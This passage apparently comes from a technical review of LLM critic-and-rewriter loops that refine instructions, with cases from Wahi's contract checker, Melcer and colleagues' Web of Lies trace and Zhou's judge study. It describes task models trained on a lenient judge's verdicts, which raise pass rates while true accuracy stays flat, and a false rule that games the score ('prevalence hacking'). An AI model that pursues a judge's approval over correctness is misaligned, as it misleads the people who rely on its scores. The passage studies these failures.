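A critic can notice every fault and still prioritize the wrong one. One of Wahi's contract cases contained an illegal initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal, and a stray semicolon in a fragment about notice periods. The task model correctly flagged the sentence about the term, but the judge marked this as a failure because the model hadn't flagged the fragment with the semicolon. A human expert who reviewed the verdict concluded that the judge had treated a typo as more important than a three-year commitment.

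A critic that has to explain this "failure" would naturally recommend closer attention to punctuation. The automatic checks in Wahi's system normally reject any change with more than two edits to the instruction, so a rule about semicolons, though harmless in itself, would use half the allowance for that round.

In a third code example, the judge mistook a fault for a merit. A software library contained live passwords in its source code, and its parsing functions silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as defensive. Wahi prints no expert score for this case. The judge had evidently examined the error handling and misjudged its value, so a reminder to read more carefully wouldn't have helped. A critic that made the same mistake could recommend suppressing errors, and that advice would then enter the task model's instructions.

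Some evidence suggests that written criticism also misplaces its emphasis. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest language models, unlike earlier ones, draw most of their criticism of a paper from its appendix. The pattern held across several models and conferences. Human reviewers weigh the main text and the appendix differently, whereas the models treat the paper as one unit. However, the study relied on a language model to trace each criticism to its place in the paper, and its human reviews came from different papers and years. It also didn't check whether the criticisms were valid, so the appendices may have deserved them.

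If a critic gave a remark about a rare exception near the end of a long policy as much attention as one about its central rule, the exceptions would become more and more detailed over several rounds while the main rule stayed vague.

### Insistence on particular wording

Two correct explanations of the same fault can use very different words. In another of Wahi's cases, the task model and the human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. TheModel explained that the contractor couldn't deliver such a target, while the reviewer explained that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

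The likely edit would instruct the task model to use that phrase. Explanations would then match the reference more often without becoming more accurate. When a judge's score determines which edits are kept, the loop can learn to copy such wording. The edit can still be useful, since a compliance team may need every report to use the same term so that staff can search for it. The critic receives only the mismatch, so it can't determine whether the term matters.

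The wording of the criticism can be just as rigid. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) collected 15 criticisms of each article over five runs and grouped them by subject. "Limited scope of analysis/narrow focus" ranked third, with a count of 78. The complaint is easy to make because almost every article leaves something out. So do instructions, which are narrow on purpose. ProTeGi's critic made the same complaint about the instruction for detecting jailbreaks, and the rewriter changed the task.

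*GoodPoint* (2026) also found that models without special training gave bland, general feedback on papers, and that the problem was worst in small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is a reason to be cautious about using a small critic to save money, because general feedback leads to general rules, such as "be clear" or "consider the context", which give the task model little to act on.

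### Faults the critic does not notice

Faults the critic misses don't appear in the loop's record, because the critic doesn't comment on outputs it accepts as correct.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how often this happens when a judge has no reference label. The task model, Qwen3-4B, answered 1,319 grade-school math problems in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy down to about 21%. The same model then judged its own answers and accepted 72% of them.

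If $a$ is the task model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am$$

With $a = 0.209$, $f = 0.651$ and a very small $m$, the gap is about 0.51. The formula also limits the gap to at most $1-a$, so a lenient judge does little harm when the task model is nearly always right. It does the most harm when the model is often wrong, which is when people most want to improve the instruction.

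Zhou next trained the task model on the judge's verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. These results come from one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (judging itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
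| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The middle column is the better guide for a loop that edits instructions, because such a loop doesn't retrain the task model. Even in that column, three models from different developers all accepted 44% of the wrong answers, so a second critic from another company would miss many of the same faults. All of these judges are small by current standards. The problem also shrank when the task model could reason step by step, with accuracy of about 84% and a gap of less than 9 points after training.

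Qwen3-4B got 93% of the problems right when it solved them without seeing the proposed answers, so the cause wasn't a lack of ability. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge, which then rates how plausible that answer looks. TextGrad's critic also reads the output without first working out its own answer, so the same effect could occur there, although Zhou measured verdicts and not comments. A reference label reduces the risk because the critic can at least see from it that the answer is wrong, even if it then misses the reason.

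In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models chose the best of several answers they had written themselves. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers did not score significantly higher than answers picked at random. Those models are now old, and the lack of a significant gain doesn't prove there was no gain. But the result was an early reason for concern about loops in which one model both does the work and criticises it.

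Written reviews show similar omissions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large on 145 errors planted in papers. Under ordinary requests, the models detected only a small fraction of them. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the content roughly doubled detection, so the wording of the request explains part of why they missed errors. Showing them the papers' figures made detection worse.

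Even these results may be too favourable, because planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. The test in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used contradictions that a language model had written into papers. Human raters checked 50 of them and found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences. All the review systems in the study did worse on real mistakes than on these contradictions.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that every model it tested named poor writing as a weakness less often than human reviewers did. The gap ranged from 5.3 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash to 11.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-235B. This seems at odds with the idea that models overvalue polish, but they may reward polish in their scores and still rarely criticize its absence. If the same holds for instructions, a critic would raise few objections as the text became longer and harder to read, and the person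 maintaining it would notice the problem before the critic did.

### The duty to find something wrong

Some critics find fault because the request leaves them no other option, as in ProTeGi, where the critic must give four reasons. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints the request for a later method that builds on TextGrad. It asks for "feedback and criticism", gives improving the metric as the only goal, and ends with "Be very creative, critical, and intelligent." The printed request does not give the critic the option of answering that the instruction needs no change.

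TextGrad's request ends with the same sentence, but its standing prompt lets the critic stay silent about a text that already works well. Xu and colleagues don't print a standing prompt. They started from TextGrad, so their critic may have received the same permission, but their appendix doesn't show whether it did.

The critic's permission to stay silent is also limited, because it applies when the objective has already been met. The objective can itself be a complaint, like the needless request for a shorter answer about the animals, and an unresolved complaint suggests that the objective hasn't been met. The rewriter is then asked to send back only "the improved variable". It could return the old text unchanged, but neither TextGrad's request nor STEVE's mentions this option.

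TextGrad gives the critic more room to find no fault when it revises single answers to science questions, because the prompt tells the critic to "see if there is a reason why the prediction could be incorrect".

Xu and colleagues tested how criticism based on correct answers affects instructions. In one illustration, an instruction started at 74.1% accuracy. One update based on a wrong answer raised this to 88.9%, and one based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. The effects were smaller in full runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the task model.

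| Answers that the critic saw | Grade-school mathematics | General-knowledge reasoning | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting instruction) | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

The table supports the conclusion that criticism of correct answers didn't help, which is weaker than Xu and colleagues' claim that it consistently made the instruction worse. Accuracy rose slightly on one task and fell by less than 2 points on the others, and each test set had only 100 questions. But the method normally returns whichever version did best on separate validation data, including the starting instruction, which may have hidden some of the damage. The third row's figures are identical to those for ordinary TextGrad in the main results, so this variant may have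 lacked STEVE's acceptance test, and comparing it with the last row may not isolate the effect of the choice of examples.

Xu and colleagues explain the poor result by saying that a critic makes random or stylistic remarks when forced to comment on a correct output. Even when the remarks are random, the pressure to change something is a bias because it is the same in every case. It would tend to make a good instruction longer, because the easiest way for a rewriter to address a complaint is to add a sentence.

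Showing the critic only failures reduces this pressure if the failures are real. The critic in Wahi's system sees only the task model's failures, but these can include correct answers that a judge marked wrong, such as the explanation without the standard phrase.

Comment counts from peer review suggest that models make many comments even without such a rule. In *GoodPoint*, human reviewers made an average of 5.7 separate points about a paper, while Gemini-3-flash made 10.8, Llama-3.1-8B 12.0, GPT-5.2 20.7 and Qwen-3-8B 20.9. The extra points may include real faults that a busy reviewer leaves out, but some of the people who assessed the feedback complained of invented problems.

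In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, however, both models gave papers consistently higher scores than human reviewers did. The two studies used different models, so they don't show that the same model both scores generously and complains freely. But a critic that scores leniently may still cause a good instruction to be changed, because the rewriter receives the complaints and may not receive the score.

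## How one mistaken criticism becomes a standing rule

Melcer and colleagues traced one false remark from a critic's evaluation of a logic puzzle to a finished instruction, and they print most of the texts in between. They picked this run because its instruction did unusually well on Web of Lies, so the case shows that a false rule can arise and succeed, but not how often this happens.

Each Web of Lies puzzle in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) asks whether three people tell the truth, and the answer for each person is yes, no or unknown. In some puzzles, a solver can work out whether each of the three tells the truth. Others include loops. If Ann says that Ben tells the truth and Ben says the same of Ann, both could be honest or both could be lying, and without further clues the right answer for each is "unknown". If Carl then says that Ann and Ben are either both honest or both liars, he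 is telling the truth in either case, so the solver has to keep reasoning after finding the loop.

The run used the scoring critic described earlier, which never sees the reference label.

### From one puzzle to every puzzle

In the batch where the rule began, the task model answered "unknown" throughout. One of the three puzzles asked about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, only one of whom was indeterminate. The critic gave the answer a score of 0, which was fair because the other two had definite answers. But it also wrote, incorrectly, that all three told the truth. It named three other people as known truth-tellers and wrote that the rest followed from "careful analysis", without offering a proof.

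| Text | What its writer received | Wording about "unknown" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | puzzle, answer | all three people tell the truth | false claim about one puzzle |
| Comment on the outputs | puzzles, answers, evaluations | "these logic puzzles are designed to have definitive answers" | generalisation from a few cases |
| Comment on the instruction | puzzles, answers, instruction, comment on the outputs | the instruction "should strongly emphasize" this | stronger wording |
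| New instruction | old instruction, task description, comment on the instruction | "avoid concluding 'unknown' prematurely" | loss of the original case |
| Instruction two iterations later | the same kinds of text, from later batches | "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" | stronger wording again |

The comment on the outputs based its general claim on three scores of 0, although three puzzles aren't enough to tell how the others were made. The word "these" probably helped the claim spread, because it can refer to just the three puzzles in a comment on their outputs, but in an instruction it covers every later puzzle.

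The comment on the outputs also contained better advice, to answer "unknown" only after confirming that the information is insufficient. That advice at least allows for puzzles that don't give enough information. The comment on the instruction left out the confirmation but kept the demand to exhaust every possibility first, and it listed the claim about definitive answers at the top of its eight recommendations.

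The rewriter could not trace the claim to a mistake about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, because its request contained no puzzles, answers or evaluations. The rule also spread over the next two iterations, and the finished instruction repeats it in the sections on organising information and on dead ends and in the closing reminder. The instruction still allows the task model to answer "unknown" after an exhaustive search. But it also contains a line that the people in the question "ALWAYS have determinable truth values", which would mean that no search could properly end that way.

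The best chance to catch the error was at the evaluation, because the program held the reference label. Comparing the critic's claimed answer with the label would have exposed the mistake, but comparing scores would not, since 0 was the right score. The model that commented on the outputs had the puzzles and could have solved them again, but it was asked for guidance based on the evaluation, not to check it. The model that commented on the instruction had the puzzles but not the evaluation, so it couldn't detect that the claim lacked a proof. The rewriter had only the task description to check the rule against. The remaining check was the acceptance test, which compares total accuracy, and the false rule raised that.

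### Why the false rule raised the score

Melcer and colleagues divided the finished instruction into eight sections. They tested it with each section removed in turn and then with each section alone, running each version five times. The third section, which contains the main warning against "unknown", affected accuracy, though they don't state the size of the effect in the text. They call the rule "prevalence hacking", meaning that it improves results on the common answers by telling the model never to give the rare one.

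The test doesn't quite isolate the false claim. Removing the third section also removes its instructions to assume that a person is lying and follow the consequences, to try every combination, and to rule out whatever leads to a contradiction, all of which are sound methods for such puzzles. Versions of the ban also remain elsewhere in the text. Deleting only the sentences about definitive answers, wherever they occur, would have been a cleaner test.

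Still, the explanation is plausible, because "unknown" is rarely correct in Web of Lies and the task model was usually wrong when it gave that answer. An invented example shows how a ban can raise accuracy. Suppose there are 100 puzzles, each about one person, and 90 have a definite answer while 10 don't. The task model, following the original instruction, solves 50 of the 90, gets 10 wrong and answers "unknown" to the other 30. It also correctly answers "unknown" to 8 of the 10 puzzles that have no definite answer. Then a new rule bans "unknown", and the task model guesses yes or no wherever it would have given that answer.

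| Correct answers | Definite answer (90) | Truly unknown (10) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| With the ban | 65 | 0 | 65 |

Total accuracy rises by 7 points without any better reasoning, while accuracy on the rare class falls from 80% to zero. In general, let $u$ be the number of solvable puzzles that the task model currently answers with "unknown", $g$ the share of these it gets right once it has to commit, and $k$ the number of truly unknown puzzles it currently gets right. The ban raises the total whenever

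$$g\,u > k$$

which here means 15 against 8. The result depends on the mix of puzzles. If half of them were truly unknown and the task model behaved the same way within each group, the original instruction would get about 68 right and the instruction with the ban about 36. An instruction refined on one mix could therefore do much worse on another, and the score from the refinement would give no hint of it.

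Guessing helps less in the real task. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* puts the chance of guessing correctly at 1 in 8 for the puzzles that have only yes-or-no answers, which implies that the answers for all three people must be right. If the task model had left all three open in each of the 30 puzzles, guessing would get only about 4 of them right, and the total would fall from 58 to about 54. In batches like the one Melcer and colleagues traced, the rule can only have helped if it also made the task model keep reasoning. That would fit the mixture of a false claim and sound methods in the third section.

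The acceptance test may even have helped the loop find such rules. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues compared 40 runs that had no acceptance test with 15 runs at each setting from one to five candidates tested per batch. Testing five candidates led to significantly higher accuracy than no test (p = 0.0014), but testing one did not (p = 0.44). They conclude that the benefit in this setting came mainly from more chances to discover a high-scoring instruction, and less from rejecting bad edits. Testing more candidates also makes it more likely that one contains a false rule that happens to raise the score.

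### The milder rule from true labels

When the evaluation shows the true label, the comments have to account for puzzles where "unknown" is right. Melcer and colleagues report that the instructions from such runs typically contain a milder rule, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". This rule is more accurate, but the task model often followed it only in part, gave up early and scored lower.

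Ma and colleagues had reported a similar problem with older models. Even when a criticism was valid, the rewriter often failed to turn it into a suitable instruction in one step, partly because the task model followed instructions unpredictably. A loop that keeps whatever scores best may therefore select a false rule over a true one if the task model follows the false rule more consistently.

An instruction can also keep a model from giving up by supplying a procedure instead of a ban. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes how another optimizer's instruction for Web of Lies developed. The initial version, which scored 52%, gave basic definitions of truth-tellers and liars, and the task model got lost in long chains of statements. Later versions supplied a procedure, such as starting from one certain fact and working outwards. One version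 included a separate step for proof by contradiction, which the paper describes as theoretically more robust for undecidable cases. This kind of rule gives the task model a way to find out whether an answer exists, without requiring it to assume that one does.

Adding a correction to a strongly worded rule may not be enough. Wahi describes an instruction that firmly required the task model to read a reference file, even in tests where the model had no access to files. Four cases timed out. The rewriter added an exception further down, which fixed two of them. All four passed when nearly the same exception was placed at the top of the section, with explicit wording that it took priority. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a mild sentence about truly unknown answers, added at the end, might not override an earlier "ALWAYS" or "NEVER".

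### A false label that removed correct rules

Feedback can also cause correct rules to be deleted. In Wahi's contract-review system, human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke a rule and explained why in a comment. A program then converted these records into reference labels by searching the metadata for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program recorded "no violation", even when the reviewer's comment clearly described one.

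One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labelled it compliant. The task model correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge, following the label, counted this as a false alarm. The loop then treated the correct warning as an error to fix, so the rewriter removed the tax rules from the instruction. With the new instruction, the task model's answers agreed better with the labels, but the model was worse at finding violations.

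This could happen without any of the models being biased. The judge applied the label it received, and the diagnosis explained an error that the label had created. Wahi's acceptance rule, as printed, wouldn't have prevented the deletion. It keeps an edit if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall, so even a deletion with no measurable effect would stay, and the false label was used to calculate that pass rate. The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and protect the output format, while a language model reviews the edit for qualities such as generality and conciseness. A short, tidy deletion could pass all of these checks.

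The error was easiest to catch before the loop started, by comparing the labels with the reviewers' comments. Within the loop, the critic could have responded that the warning was correct, but only if its prompt allowed it to dispute a label. After the edit, the error was harder to see, because a reader could notice the missing tax rules only by comparing the instruction with an earlier version. In the Web of Lies instruction, a reader can question the claim about definitive answers without such a comparison.

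This case seems to conflict with the finding by Melcer and colleagues that false labels did no significant harm. One likely reason for the difference is that their loops started from a one-line instruction, which had no correct rules to lose. Their false labels were also random answers to logic puzzles, which don't point to any particular rule. Wahi's faulty program, by contrast, always turned violations into non-violations, so each error counted against whichever rule had caught the violation. This explanation is untested. A fair test would start from an instruction with many correct rules and flip only the labels that depend on one of them.

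In Wahi's case, the false label also helped decide whether the edit stayed. Melcer and colleagues tested this effect separately, in runs that already had false training labels. Also using false labels in the acceptance test significantly lowered accuracy in only one of 12 comparisons, on Multistep Arithmetic. With five runs per condition, the researchers could have detected only very large losses.

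### Other published traces

Pryzant and colleagues print shorter traces, each covering a single ProTeGi step before selection. In their hate-speech example, the starting instruction was to decide whether a text was hate speech. The task model answered Yes to an angry comment asking whether a 27-year maximum sentence was justice, or whether Muslim lives didn't matter, but the label was No. The critic objected that the instruction assumed hate speech was always explicit. That assumption could make a model miss an indirect insult, but here the model had raised a false alarm.

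The rewriter replaced the question with one about language that "targets a group of people" because of religion, gender or other characteristics. Pryzant and colleagues conclude that it ignored this criticism and used its own knowledge to redefine hate speech. A better criticism might therefore have made no difference to this edit.

In the sarcasm example, the task model missed the sarcasm in a tweet that called two named men stray dogs released by their masters. The critic wrote only that the instruction wasn't specific enough and that it gave no context. The rewriter's new question was whether the tweet was "ridiculing an individual or organization in a satirical manner". This wording fits the tweet well but leaves out sarcasm about the weather or a late train. The critic hadn't mentioned individuals or organizations, so that detail came from either the tweet or the rewriter.

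Unlike the rewriter in the Web of Lies case, ProTeGi's rewriter receives the errors along with the criticism. Seeing the original case lets it check the criticism, but may also lead it to write a rule that fits that one example too closely.

Some optimizers, such as GEPA, diagnose the fault and edit the instruction in a single step, so a reader can see what changed but not which supposed cause led to the change. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that GEPA, starting from a defective instruction, lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 23.81% to 13.50%. From the same instruction, the paper's alternative, VISTA, reached 87.57%. VISTA first writes labelled hypotheses about what is wrong and tests them on small batches, and it handles the rewriting separately. It also restarts its search at random from time to time, so the separate hypotheses may account for only part of the gain.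 The hypotheses do record the supposed cause behind each edit, so a person could check them for claims like the one about definitive answers.

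## What is lost when criticisms are pooled or passed along

Most loops combine criticisms before they edit the instruction. Some pool them, using one model call to turn the faults of many cases into a single set of recommendations. Others run several model calls in sequence and pass feedback on the final output back through the chain, with a model rewording it at each call. In both cases, details of the original errors can be lost, and the model can replace them with its own general advice.

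Suppose the message-sorting instruction produces four errors, and the critic comments on each:

> - A stranger has logged in to the customer's account. Treat this as urgent even if the customer writes "no rush".
> - "ASAP" appears only in a newsletter that the customer forwarded. Ignore quoted text.
> - The refund is due in three weeks. Compare the due date with the date of the message.
> - The customer wrote in Portuguese and the model answered "Sim". The answer must be Yes or No in any language.

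Asked for one recommendation, the critic might write:

> Define urgency more clearly and tell the model to consider the full context of each message.

This advice isn't wrong, and it loosely covers the first three remarks, but it doesn't explain what to do with a forwarded newsletter and leaves out the language problem. A critic could have written it without reading any of the messages. When advice draws less on the cases, more of it comes from the critic's own preferences and phrasing habits.

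Pooling can also help. If all four errors had involved calm messages with close deadlines, one rule about deadlines would have been better than four rules about flights, parcels, rent and exams.

### More cases in one step

*Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure this loss in the instruction text itself. It uses ACE, which builds a system prompt as a list of short entries based on a model's reflections on its earlier attempts. On Formula, a test of calculations from financial filings, the finished prompt shrank from 264 entries to 21 when the number of reflections per update rose from 1 to 100, and accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.5%. On a second financial task, the prompt shrank from 246 entries to 11 as the number of reflections per update increased, and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.6%.

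The reflections all fit within the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so nothing was cut off. Li and colleagues found that generic reminders had replaced specific entries, such as exact rounding procedures. The task model also marked entries as helpful when it used them. With one reflection per update, 19 Formula entries received at least three of these marks, but with 100 reflections per update, none did. Part of this difference may be due to timing, because entries written in a few large updates have fewer chances to be marked.

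Larger batches also mean fewer updates, which could explain a shorter prompt even if pooling lost nothing. A comparison on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, makes this less likely. With 40 reflections pooled in one call, the prompt had 526 tokens (word fragments) and the average score was 55.7. Combee pooled the same number in small groups and then merged the results, which gave a prompt of 6,887 tokens and a score of 65.8. It also used each reflection twice, so the grouping may not explain all of the difference.

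The AppWorld results also show that some pooling is useful. Without Combee, the score was 58.1 with one reflection per update, 65.4 with ten and 55.7 with forty.

*Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) reports a similar turning point for TextGrad, which gives the rewriter all of a batch's criticisms at once. GPT-4o-mini solved algebra problems, and GPT-4o served as both critic and rewriter. When every step used the whole training set, accuracy rose until the set reached 50 examples and then fell. At 110 examples, the text reached the context limit. With small batches, the loop could use 300 examples and beat the best whole-set result by just over half a percentage point, but accuracy swung widely between steps, especially with batches of five.

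Each run went through the data twice, so a whole-set run made only two edits, and the small-batch runs had the advantage of making more. That doesn't explain the fall in accuracy after 50 examples, since all the whole-set runs made the same number of edits. But the accuracy figures don't show whether the critic's advice became more general or the critic overlooked some of the errors.

### Sorting the criticisms first

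If mixing unrelated faults causes the loss, sorting them beforehand should reduce it. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, tested this on rubrics for grading written answers. They call the problem "rule dilution". Their program groups errors by the correct grade and the grade given, such as answers that deserved 0 but received 1, and shows the critic one group at a time. In one example, the critic found that the task model gave a point for phrases like "some understanding", and recommended a score of 0 unless the answer cited specific student work.

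The program also merged the rules for all error types into one set and tested it against the rules for single types. A single-type rule produced the best final rubric in 93% of cases, but each round had up to four single-type rules and only one merged set. If all the candidates had been equally good, a single-type rule would have won up to 80% of the time.

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group criticisms that call for similar corrections and write one general criticism for each group. In the paper's example, one answer leaked an organization's name, another leaked a location, and a third refused too much. The model merged the criticisms of the first two into a general rule about replacing identifying details and kept the third separate. Pooling all three would have mixed demands to reveal less and to refuse less.

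With GPT-5-mini in every role, adding this step raised the score from 69.3 to 71.9 on questions that need several documents, and from 89.6 to 93.1 on a privacy task. The resulting edits were somewhat less likely to fix the cases that prompted them, but more likely to improve results on validation data. General wording can therefore help when the cases share a fault. The experiment added grouping and generalising together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

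### Four criteria in one criticism

An instruction for a judge often covers several criteria, and a critic can comment on each separately or on all of them at once. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, compared these options on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source article. The task model, Qwen3-8B, had to rate summaries on the same criteria and scale. Its starting instruction for each criterion was only "Rate from 1 to 5". The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B served as both critic and rewriter.

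Each step had three stages. The critic commented on the task model's ratings, then turned its comments into advice on the instruction, and the rewriter edited the instruction. Darshan and Divekar varied which stages handled the criteria separately and which jointly. They ran each setup three times for 12 steps, with and without an acceptance test.

Performance here is Spearman's rank correlation with the experts' ratings, which is 1 if the two orderings of the summaries match and 0 if they are unrelated. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the texts from 1 to 10 for specificity (how closely the advice focuses on one criterion) and adherence (how well the new instruction follows the advice). Where the table gives two figures, the first is with the acceptance test and the second without it.

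| Setup | Comments on ratings | Advice | Rewriting | Specificity | Adherence | Best gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent runs, one criterion each | separate | separate | separate | about 9.0 | 8.7 / 8.5 | 0.031 / 0.015 |
| One prompt, all stages separate | separate | separate | separate | about 9.0 | 8.8 / 8.7 | 0 / 0 |
| Joint rewriting | separate | separate | joint | about 9.0 | 7.9 / 7.8 | 0 / 0.007 |
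| Joint advice and rewriting | separate | joint | joint | about 3.7 | 8.1 / 7.8 | 0 / 0 |
| All stages joint | joint | joint | joint | about 3.7 | 7.9 / 8.0 | 0.012 / 0 |

Specificity fell from 9.0 to 3.7 when the critic advised on all four criteria together. It fell similarly, from 8.8 to 4.2, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the advice, so the drop isn't unique to one critic.

The rating scale explains part of the drop. It assigns the lowest score to advice that is generic or "mostly addresses other tasks". Joint advice with one precise paragraph for each of the four criteria would therefore score poorly on every criterion, because three quarters of it would concern the others. Darshan and Divekar also limited the advice to three paragraphs, which left little room to cover all four. A low score alone doesn't prove that the advice had become vague.

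The differences between criteria are stronger evidence of critic bias, because even coverage should have produced similar scores. In the joint setups, coherence received the most specific advice, with a score that stayed at about 5.0, while the score for consistency fell to about 2.5. Darshan and Divekar suggest that the coherence criterion is worded like the general comments on writing quality that the critic falls back on when handling several criteria.

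Consistency also gained the most from focused advice. In the independent runs with an acceptance test, its correlation rose from 0.256 to 0.363. The correlation for coherence rose from 0.308 to 0.338, and those for fluency and relevance got slightly worse.

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison for adherence, because the rewriter handled all four criteria at once in both setups and only the advice changed. Specificity fell by more than half while adherence hardly moved, so the rewriter followed unfocused advice about as faithfully as focused advice. Because it didn't filter the advice, the critic's default vocabulary can pass straight into the instruction. Some requests to rewriters do little to encourage filtering. Melcer and colleagues asked theirs to "Apply the feedback to the prompt to improve it."

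This measure has a weakness too. When rating adherence, Claude was told to consider only suggestions about the criterion in question. Some joint advice may have contained few of these, which would have made them easy to follow. No human checked either set of ratings.

Darshan and Divekar print one instruction produced from joint advice after a single step. It is specific, with a separate definition for each criterion and a requirement of "no factual or inferential contradictions" for a top consistency score. However, it also has the task model lower the relevance score for unsupported claims, which are closer to a consistency problem, so the two criteria overlap. Either the joint advice was more useful than its rating suggests, or the rewriter supplied the definitions from its own knowledge.

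Performance also doesn't closely track specificity. The shared prompt never improved when all stages were separate, even though the advice was highly specific, but it improved slightly when all stages were joint. When specific advice was used for joint rewriting without an acceptance test, the score fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step. In 6 of the 10 configurations, no later prompt beat "Rate from 1 to 5", although the table reports the best of 12 steps. Unfocused criticism can't fully explain these failures.

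### Good instructions that interfere with each other

To look for another cause, Darshan and Divekar took the best instruction for each criterion from the independent runs and combined the four in one prompt. They chose the instructions by their results on the test data, which should have favoured the combination. They tried six ways of choosing, and every combination did worse than the plain starting prompt, with correlations from 0.120 to 0.232 against about 0.28.

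Pooled criticism can't have caused this loss, because the critic had worked on each criterion separately. Darshan and Divekar attribute the loss to the uneven lengths of the instructions, arguing that the task model gave the long ones too much attention and the brief ones too little. They didn't test this explanation by making the lengths equal. In one combination, the correlation for consistency fell to 0.105, while the correlation for relevance was higher than under the starting prompt.

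If they are right, a critic could cause harm even when its advice is sound. A critic that gave more advice on one criterion would make that part of the instruction longer, and the other parts would lose influence even though nobody had changed them.

### Feedback that passes through several calls

Many systems divide a job among several model calls. In a coding system, one call might analyse the problem, a second write the code, a third write tests and a fourth produce the final version. TextGrad sends feedback on the final version back through the chain, so the call that analysed the problem receives it last.

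Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, describe two ways in which this fails. In an exploding textual gradient, each call keeps the feedback it received and adds its own analysis, until the useful correction is buried or the text exceeds the context window. In a vanishing textual gradient, the system shortens the feedback at each call and the details disappear. For feedback that has passed through $k$ calls, with length $B_k$ and specificity $S_k$ (here on a scale from 0 to 1), they write

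$$B_k \ge c\,\gamma^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_k \le C\,\alpha^k$$

on average, where $c$ and $C$ are constants, $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If each call preserved 80% of the useful detail, about 11% would remain after ten calls. The constant rate of loss is an assumption of the model, not a measurement.

They illustrate the second failure with a bug report. The right correction is to change ">=" to ">" on line 42 of one file. The feedback at first includes the names of the failed tests, the function and the file. After three rewordings, it has become "Consider refining comparison logic; edge cases need care," which could apply to a great many programs.

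To measure the effect of depth, Chen and colleagues extended a coding system from 4 stages to 20 by adding stages that reformatted code, improved its documentation and checked its style. They counted an update as useful if a stage's output improved after the feedback.

| Stages in the chain | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of full feedback, in tokens | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 19,000 | 42,000 |
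| Useful updates with summarised feedback | 36% | 22% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| Useful updates with a separate critic at each stage | 37% | 36% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

The lengths come from the paper's graph. Its text gives a rise from 2,000 to over 32,000 tokens, still at least sixteenfold. The second row concerns outputs and measures specificity only indirectly. The added stages made mostly cosmetic changes, so the feedback may have had little to improve. However, the last row shows the paper's own method, which replaces the long chain of feedback with a critic at each stage, and there the feedback remained useful in about a third of cases. This suggests that much of the decline came from passing the feedback along.

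Summarising did far less damage in systems of ordinary length. It lowered TextGrad's scores by less than one point on four benchmarks where the systems had two to four adjustable instructions each. The severe losses may therefore be limited to long chains.

*Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (2025) studies participants who each refine an instruction on their own data and then merge the results. Joining the texts end to end exceeded length limits, and summarising them lost information, particularly when the participants' changes were complex or varied. *TextResNet* (2026) sends feedback to the part of a system that caused the fault. Without this routing, its optimizer took longer to converge, which the paper attributes to accumulated noise.

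Chen and colleagues also claim that bias accumulates along the chain, because a small misjudgment near the end can grow as it travels back. They measured length and useful updates, but not bias. The claim is plausible when one model writes all the feedback. Suppose each call asks for slightly more detail than the task needs, and the excess again consists of a constant bias $b$ and a random error $e_j$. After $k$ calls, the total excess is

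$$kb + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

The random part typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, so over nine calls it would triple while the bias grew ninefold. This sum ignores that real calls may also correct one another. In the Web of Lies run, the claim that the puzzles have definitive answers grew stronger from one comment to the next, but that is a single case. A better test would count how often the critic's stock phrases appear in the feedback at each step of a long chain.

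## How biases build up over repeated rewrites

A critic has the same bias in every round of a refinement loop, so a finished instruction may contain much more of that bias than any single comment does. The amount depends on how the edits combine. The two models below illustrate this with invented numbers and give different answers.

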